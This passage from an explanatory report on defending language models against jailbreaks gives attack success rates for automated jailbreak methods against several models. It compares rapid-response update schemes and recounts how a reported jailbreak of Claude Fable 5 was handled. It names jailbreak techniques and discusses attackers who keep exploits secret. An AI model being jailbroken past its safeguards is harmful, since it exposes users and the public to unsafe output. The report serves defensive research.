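| GLM 5.2, AutoDAN-Turbo | 30.3% | 23.1% | 7.1% |
| GLM 5.2, X-Teaming | 15.6% | 10.1% | 8.5% |
| Kimi K3, AutoDAN-Turbo | 19.4% | 12.2% | 10.4% |
| Kimi K3, X-Teaming | 28.1% | 13.9% | 10.5% |

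Here the feedback concerns the attacker's own prompts and arrives before the next task. But the judge is the same model, run in a separate call, so an attack that fools the model in both calls does not change the rules. The judge reports only harm and its cause, not the correct reply. The advantage over fixed defenses was large for DeepSeek and small for Kimi K3. These results are averages over a test, so they do not show whether the errors would eventually stop, as the mixture bound requires.

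| Update method | Source of feedback | Delay | Did attackers adapt to the updates? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peng and colleagues | A judge, assumed correct | Not measured | No |
| Piet and colleagues | The detector's own labels | Up to a week | No |
| Ming and colleagues | Customers, testers and live traffic, confirmed by people | 16–24 hours after confirmation | Unknown |
| Le and colleagues | The defended model, acting as judge | One task | Yes |

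Developers of the largest models get much of their feedback from people who look for jailbreaks to report them. Anthropic pays for reports of universal jailbreaks, which work for many requests, and hires firms to watch public forums and black markets for others. Government testers have given Anthropic a universal jailbreak that an automated system developed from a weaker one, and the company used it to improve its safeguards. After testing exposed two broad weaknesses in an earlier set of filters, Anthropic built a new version. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) reports that in over 1,700 hours of testing, no attack on the new version got answers to all eight target questions that were as detailed as an unprotected model's.

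Such testing did not prevent a jailbreak of Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic released in June 2026. According to *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS, US officials heard within days that researchers at Amazon and other companies had jailbroken the model. The Commerce Department barred foreign nationals from using it, and Anthropic shut off public access. Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* describes the model's later return with a filter aimed at the reported technique. ThreatCluster's *Anthropic Launches Cyber Jailbreak Severity Framework for Fable 5 Safeguards* (2026) reports that the filter blocks over 99% of such attempts. That figure covers one known technique, and Anthropic expects that someone will eventually find a universal jailbreak.

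In this case, the people who found the error reported it. An attacker who keeps a jailbreak secret supplies no feedback and can use it until monitoring or someone else's report exposes it. Peng and colleagues therefore recommend relying on rapid response only where each failure does limited harm, since a patch comes too late if a single reply can cause a disaster.
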